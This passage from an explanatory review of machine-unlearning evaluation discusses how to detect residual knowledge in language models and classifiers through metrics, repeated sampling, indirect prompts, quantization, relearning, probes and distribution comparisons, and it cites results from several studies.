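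Utility also doesn't measure damage outside its own test questions. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, the original model scored 51 per cent, ME+GD 49 and GA+GD only 7. On GSM8K, they scored 76, 70 and 27 per cent respectively. GA+GD did do more harm than ME+GD, but most of the evidence for that comes from outside the scores on retained people.

The truth ratio in the next table compares the probabilities that a model gives to false answers and to a paraphrase of the true one. If r is the ratio between them, the score on the forget set is 1 − min(r, 1/r), which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and rises as either becomes larger than the other. The table adds gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers (GA+KL), training that rewards refusals (DPO+GD), and negative preference optimisation with training on retained material (NPO+GD).

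| Score on forget set | Original model | GA+GD | ME+GD | GA+KL | DPO+GD | NPO+GD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Probability of true answer | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Truth ratio | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| Entailment | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
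| **Forget efficacy** | **0.30** | **0.90** | **0.93** | **0.86** | **0.86** | **0.68** |

The original model scores 0.30 before any unlearning, so a score of 0.30 means no progress. ME+GD ranks above GA+GD only because of the truth ratio. Without it, GA+GD would score 0.99 and ME+GD 0.97. The truth ratio is ambiguous because a model can raise it by either preferring or avoiding the true answer.

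GA+KL and DPO+GD have the same forget efficacy to two decimal places, but GA+KL gives the true answers almost no probability, while DPO+GD, which has learned to refuse, still gives them an average probability of 0.23. Searching for hidden knowledge is therefore more urgent for DPO+GD. NPO+GD has by far the lowest forgetting score of the five methods, although only 7 per cent of its answers still imply the truth. It loses points mainly because its false answers stay on the subject and resemble the old ones.

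On TOFU, Yuan and colleagues also average the two combined scores. After unlearning 200 questions, GA+GD scored 0.88 on forgetting and zero on utility, for an average of 0.44. Its token entropy on the retain set was 0.009, so its output was almost pure repetition. A model that scored 0.44 on both forgetting and utility would have the same average, although it might still write readable answers.

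## Testing for knowledge the answers do not show

An evaluator who reads every answer correctly and finds none of the facts the model was meant to forget still cannot tell whether the knowledge is gone. A test covers a limited number of questions, usually with one answer to each, and another sample or a different wording of the question might reveal a fact. Two models can also give identical answers but differ internally.

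Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) prove this second point for classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. The last layer of a classifier multiplies the internal representation h by a matrix W to get the output. If a non-zero vector z has Wz = 0, adding it to the representation leaves the output unchanged, because W(h + z) = Wh. With W = (1 0), for example, the representations (3, 0) and (3, 5) both give an output of 3. A model could add z to the representation of every example in the forget set and still give the same outputs as a retrained model. The second number in the representation would then mark the examples that the model was supposed to forget.

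The proof shows only that such a model is possible. Finding out whether unlearning leaves knowledge behind in practice takes further tests, and it makes sense to start with those that use the fewest resources. Each test needs a control, ideally a retrained model.

### Sampling many answers

Greedy decoding hides any fact that is only the model's second choice. Drawing many answers at random can reveal it. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how much the worst of k answers gives away:

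leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, Sₖ)],

where Sⱼ is the leakage score of answer j and E is the average over random draws. If the score is simply yes or no, leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers leaks the fact. To estimate it, the evaluator generates n answers to a question, counts the c answers that leak, and calculates

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. Suppose that 4 out of 200 answers leak. The estimate is 2 per cent for a single answer but 69 per cent for 50 answers.

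Reisizadeh and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.2 1B, with 200 answers to each of the 400 forget questions in TOFU. They used entailment to decide whether an answer leaked forgotten information. Cosine similarity would have been a poor choice, since an answer that gave an author's genre as fantasy instead of historical fiction scored 0.826, above the common cut-off of 0.8.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 128 |
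|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Method trained against sampled leaks | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The paper's conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to achieve true forgetting looks too strong given the retrained model's results. That model never saw the forgotten authors, yet with 128 attempts it produced an answer that implied the truth for 62.2 per cent of the questions. Many of the facts, such as an author's genre, can be guessed. The NPO model's figure was 74.5 per cent, so only the difference of about 12 points is evidence of residual knowledge.

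BLUR-NPO leaks less than the retrained model at every k in the table. The last method, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own, repeatedly samples the model's answers and adds to the forget set any that leak. Its rate of 4.1 per cent is excellent if the aim is to keep the facts out of the output. But ignorance cannot explain a rate so far below the retrained model's 62.2 per cent, so this model must be avoiding the true answers.

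The same control matters even more for multiple-choice questions, because a model that picks one of four options at random has a 90 per cent chance of being right at least once in eight attempts.

Averaging over all the sampled answers would miss most of what sampling reveals. On the questions where the NPO model had seemed safe under greedy decoding, 10.7 per cent of the sampled answers leaked. On the other 19 per cent of questions, where the greedy answer had leaked, the share of answers that leaked fell from 100 to 62.4 per cent. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall share rose only from 19 to 20.5 per cent.

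A leak can depend on a single unlikely token, after which the model completes the fact confidently. One question in a test on news articles asked the price of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the unlearned model gave "4" a probability of about 0.18. Once it had written "£45.5", it gave the final zero a probability of 0.86. These figures come from only two leaking answers.

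The sampling settings therefore affect the result. Top-p sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, using just enough of them for their combined probability to reach p. At p = 0.2, the top token is often the only candidate, and leakage on TOFU barely rose with k, even at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. At p = 1, leakage rose steeply with k. An evaluator should test the settings that users will have, as well as p = 1. Generating all 80,000 answers took only about ten minutes, and scoring them took about half an hour.

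### Asking indirectly

In the next test, the evaluator changes the questions. They can reword them, ask for the fact in another format, supply the beginning of the answer, or ask about something that depends on the fact. For example, an evaluator could check whether a model still knows who wrote *The Origin of Species* by asking which ship the book's author sailed on. Supplying the beginning of the answer can be very effective, as it was in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*.

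Correct answers count as residual knowledge if the unlearned model gives more of them than a retrained model does on the same prompts. Both models need the same number of attempts, since each rewording of a question is another chance to guess correctly.

*OPEN-MMUNLEARNING* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework for models that process images as well as text, adds some useful rules for these tests. The model has to give the correct forgotten answer, so a willing but wrong reply does not count, and neither do any words of the answer that the evaluator supplied. The evaluator also runs the same kinds of prompt on material the model was meant to keep, because if performance improves as much there, the new prompts may simply be easier to follow.

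### Reducing numerical precision

Developers often store a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory, which is called quantization. 4-bit quantization rounds each parameter to one of 16 available values.

Quantization rounds a model's parameters, which can undo unlearning. Suppose the available values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54. Both round to 0.5, so after quantization the parameter has the same value as if unlearning had never happened. This is most likely after unlearning at a low learning rate, which changes the parameters only slightly.

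The evaluator quantizes the unlearned model and asks it the forget-set questions again. If the model answers more of them correctly, the knowledge was probably still there. A positive result is easier to interpret than one from relearning, because quantization teaches the model nothing about the forgotten task, so new learning cannot explain the improvement.

The control is to quantize a retrained model in the same way and to retest the retain set, because rounding can also shift scores in general. Some quantization methods use sample texts to choose the rounding, and Chen and colleagues require that those texts contain nothing about the forgotten material. If quantization does not bring the knowledge back, that is only weak evidence that it is gone. For example, rounding will not restore a parameter that unlearning moved from 0.52 to 0.68, but the model may still hold the knowledge in another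 form.

### Relearning

A relearning test retrains the unlearned model briefly and measures how quickly the knowledge returns. The method of Chen and colleagues has three steps:

1. Divide the material about the forgotten task into a part for training and a part for testing, with no shared questions.
2. Train the unlearned model and a retrained model on the first part, with the same examples, number of steps and learning rate.
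3. Test both on the second part at several points during training.

Faster recovery in the unlearned model suggests residual knowledge, but the final score does not, because any capable model will eventually learn the material. Keeping the test questions separate also reduces the risk, which Feng and colleagues identified, that the test itself teaches the model the answers.

An evaluator without a retrained model could mix in invented facts of the same form, which the model cannot have known. If the model learns the forgotten facts much faster than the invented ones, that is some evidence that the forgotten facts were not new to it. This comparison is weaker than one with a retrained model, because real facts may be easier to infer from other things the model knows.

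In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a large relearning study with six unlearning methods and two language models. In one experiment, they applied 100 successive unlearning requests, covering scientific abstracts and computer code, to Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then briefly retrained it. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 78.9 per cent on the forget set and 65.5 per cent on the retain set. The table gives the results for gradient ascent.

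| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the two lower learning rates, unlearning looked drastic, but brief retraining reversed it, which Xu and colleagues call reversible forgetting. At the highest rate, neither score recovered. The researchers also found that the models' internal representations had largely survived in the reversible cases and changed substantially in the irreversible ones. Accuracy after unlearning was very low in both, so it could not distinguish them.

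The irreversible result is not a success, because the model also lost abilities it was meant to keep. Xu and colleagues use the term "irreversible forgetting" only for a loss limited to the forget set.

The reversible results are also weaker evidence of residual knowledge than they appear. Accuracy on the two sets collapsed and returned together, so much of what came back may have been a general ability to predict text. Several relearned models also scored higher on the forget set than the original model, the best by almost five points at 83.8 per cent, so the retraining must have taught them something. Xu and colleagues compared the results with the original model but not with a retrained one, so it is impossible to tell from their figures how much of the recovery was new learning.

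### Looking inside the model

The most demanding tests use the model's activations directly. An evaluator trains a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to predict the forgotten information from the activations while the model stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations still carry that information.

Yong and colleagues ran such a probe alongside two other tests. They studied image classifiers, not language models, so they could train ten models from scratch without the forget set. In their main experiment, a network that sorted pictures into ten classes had to forget one class, such as aeroplanes.

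Their second test was centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the representations of two models. For each model, the evaluator builds a table of how similar the model's representations are for every pair of pictures. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is 1 if both models represent the same pictures as similar. The third test measured how many epochs (passes through the training pictures) a model needed to relearn the forgotten class to 90 per cent accuracy from five pictures of it.

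| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Probe accuracy on forgotten class | CKA with retrained models | Epochs to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 98.2% | 0.58 | not applicable |
| Retrained | 0% | 45.1% | 0.80 | 44–48 (7 of 10 models) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 0.52 | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 0.60 | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 0.63 | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
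| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 0.09 | not reached (0 of 3 runs) |

The unlearning methods in the last four rows match the retrained model almost perfectly in accuracy but differ from it on the internal tests. Pairs of retrained models had a CKA between about 0.78 and 0.84, and every unlearned model fell below that range.

The control is essential because a probe can score well above chance on a model that never trained on the forgotten class. The probe reached 45.1 per cent on the retrained model, whereas guessing among ten classes would give 10 per cent. Features the network learned from other pictures evidently helped the probe recognise the class. The baseline here is therefore 45.1 per cent, so a score of 70 per cent is a sign of residual knowledge but 46 per cent is not.

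The three tests give conflicting results for individual methods. SCRUB's probe score is similar to the retrained model's, but SCRUB relearned the class about ten times faster. Its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero as it did, so it may just have started giving every picture the same label. Amnesiac has the highest probe score of the four, but it never relearned the class. SSD and POUR-D provide the best evidence of residual knowledge, because both have high probe scores and relearned faster than the retrained models while remaining more accurate on the other classes.

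A low CKA, such as Amnesiac's 0.09, means that a model's representations differ greatly from a retrained model's. This difference could be a sign of damage rather than remaining knowledge. Yong and colleagues also point out that a score within the retrained models' range does not prove complete forgetting.

A probe also does not show whether the model can use the information the probe finds. To test this with activation patching, the evaluator gives the same question to the original and the unlearned model, copies the unlearned model's activations at one layer into the original, and lets the original finish the answer. If the original still states the fact, the copied activations may have carried it. As a control, the evaluator copies activations from a retrained model instead. If the original still states the fact, its own later layers must be supplying it, so the first result is not evidence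 that the unlearned model retains the fact.

Internal tests can also be uninformative. Dorna and colleagues tried to read answers from layer 11 of a 16-layer language model, but they left this test out of their main comparison because the scores were so low.

### Testing the metrics themselves

Most of these tests still need a score for judging whether the knowledge has appeared. In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues tested 12 such scores on Llama 3.2 1B models whose training they controlled. Thirty models had learned the facts in TOFU's forget set from the original questions, paraphrased answers or biographies. Another 30 had trained on similar material without those facts, such as wrong answers or biographies of celebrities. Varying the material made it harder for a score to separate the two groups by writing style alone.

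Faithfulness here means the area under a score's ROC curve, which is the chance that the score is higher for a randomly chosen model with the knowledge than for one chosen at random without it. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. ROUGE got 0.79, so it would put about 711 of the 900 possible pairs of models in the right order.

They also measured robustness, using roughly 400 unlearned models. For each score, they kept only the models that it judged to have forgotten and that had lost no more than 20 per cent of their general usefulness. They then quantized or retrained these models and calculated

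quantization robustness = min(score before / score after, 1)

relearning robustness = min(retrained model's gain / unlearned model's gain, 1).

If quantization raises a model's score from 0.20 to 0.25, the first value is 0.8 (0.20/0.25). If relearning raises the retrained model's score by 0.3 and the unlearned model's by 0.6, the second value is 0.5 (0.3/0.6). A low value means that the score had fallen before the knowledge was gone.

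| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength, the best metric overall, measures how much of the true answer the model can complete word for word when given the beginning. Min-K%++, the worst metric, uses token probabilities to judge whether a text was in the training data. The truth ratio was the most faithful metric, but many models that scored as unlearned on it relearned the facts faster than a retrained model did.

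Changing the prompt or the reference text made ROUGE more faithful. Its faithfulness score rose from 0.79 to 0.83 when the prompt included a cooperative opening to the answer, and to 0.89 in the paraphrased version of the test.

Neither cosine similarity nor the type-token ratio (TTR) was among the 12 metrics. Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with 13 metrics on a model that processes images and text, but did not test either one. Their software includes a measure of semantic dissimilarity, but they left it out of this comparison. Cosine similarity and TTR therefore lack this kind of validation, though other researchers could test them on the models that Dorna and colleagues have released. TTR would probably do badly, since it does not measure whether an answer is true.

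The rankings also depend on the model and dataset, so a metric that worked well in one test may not work as well in another. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the best metric was BLEU, another measure of shared words, with an overall score of 0.950. ROUGE-L came second, and its robustness to relearning was 0.96, about twice the value in OpenUnlearning. Min-K%++ was again the worst, at 0.493.

Faithfulness is also an easier test than judging an unlearned model. It requires separating models that trained on the facts from models that never saw them, whereas an unlearned model may keep traces of the facts that place it somewhere in between.

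### Whether hidden traces matter

One reply to this evidence is that users see only the output. If people can reach a model only through a website, nobody outside the company can retrain it or read its activations. A developer who wants to keep a fact out of the answers can then reasonably rely on measures of the output, provided these include repeated sampling and indirect questions. Yong and colleagues accept that such measures are still useful in this setting.

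The reply fails when a developer releases the model's parameters or has promised to remove the influence of someone's data. An auditor checking that promise may have access to the model's internals and would have good reason to examine them.

A stronger objection is that recovery may be new learning, and the study by Xu and colleagues is vulnerable to it. The SSD and POUR-D results are less vulnerable, because retrained models took longer to learn from the same five pictures. But each result rests on at most three runs, and Yong and colleagues did not test language models. The case that unlearning often leaves some knowledge behind is strong, but how much remains in a large language model is still uncertain.

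### Comparing whole output distributions

A stricter output test would compare everything the unlearned model might write with everything a retrained model might write. FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), a 2025 metric, takes this approach. Both models answer the same questions, and the evaluator calculates the probability each model assigns to its own answers and to the other's.

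A standard way to turn such probabilities into a distance is

distance = E_U[log p_U(y) − log p_R(y)] + E_R[log p_R(y) − log p_U(y)].

Here p_U and p_R are the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models give to an answer y. The first average is over answers from the unlearned model, and the second is over answers from the retrained model. The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical.

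This measure penalises both leaks and excessive forgetting. Suppose a retrained model guesses an author's genre correctly 10 per cent of the time, and all wrong answers are grouped together. An unlearned model that gives the right genre 30 per cent of the time has a distance of 0.27, while one that gives it only 0.1 per cent of the time has a distance of 0.47. A score that counted only leaks would rank the second model higher, although it behaves less like a model that was never trained on the data.

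Chen and colleagues provide some indirect support for comparing distributions. The two most faithful of their 13 metrics, with faithfulness scores of 0.991 and 0.934, both compare distributions with those of a retrained model. But these metrics were less robust, and their combined scores under quantization and relearning were 0.804 and 0.689.

Retraining is the most demanding part of the test. Yong and colleagues retrained ten models in just under an hour of total computing time, but they used a small network and small pictures. For a large language model, retraining is usually practical only if the forget set came from fine-tuning. The evaluator also needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and at least two retrained models to measure how much ordinary training runs differ.

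Even a distance of zero would describe only the model's current answers to the test questions. Quantization or relearning could still bring the knowledge back.
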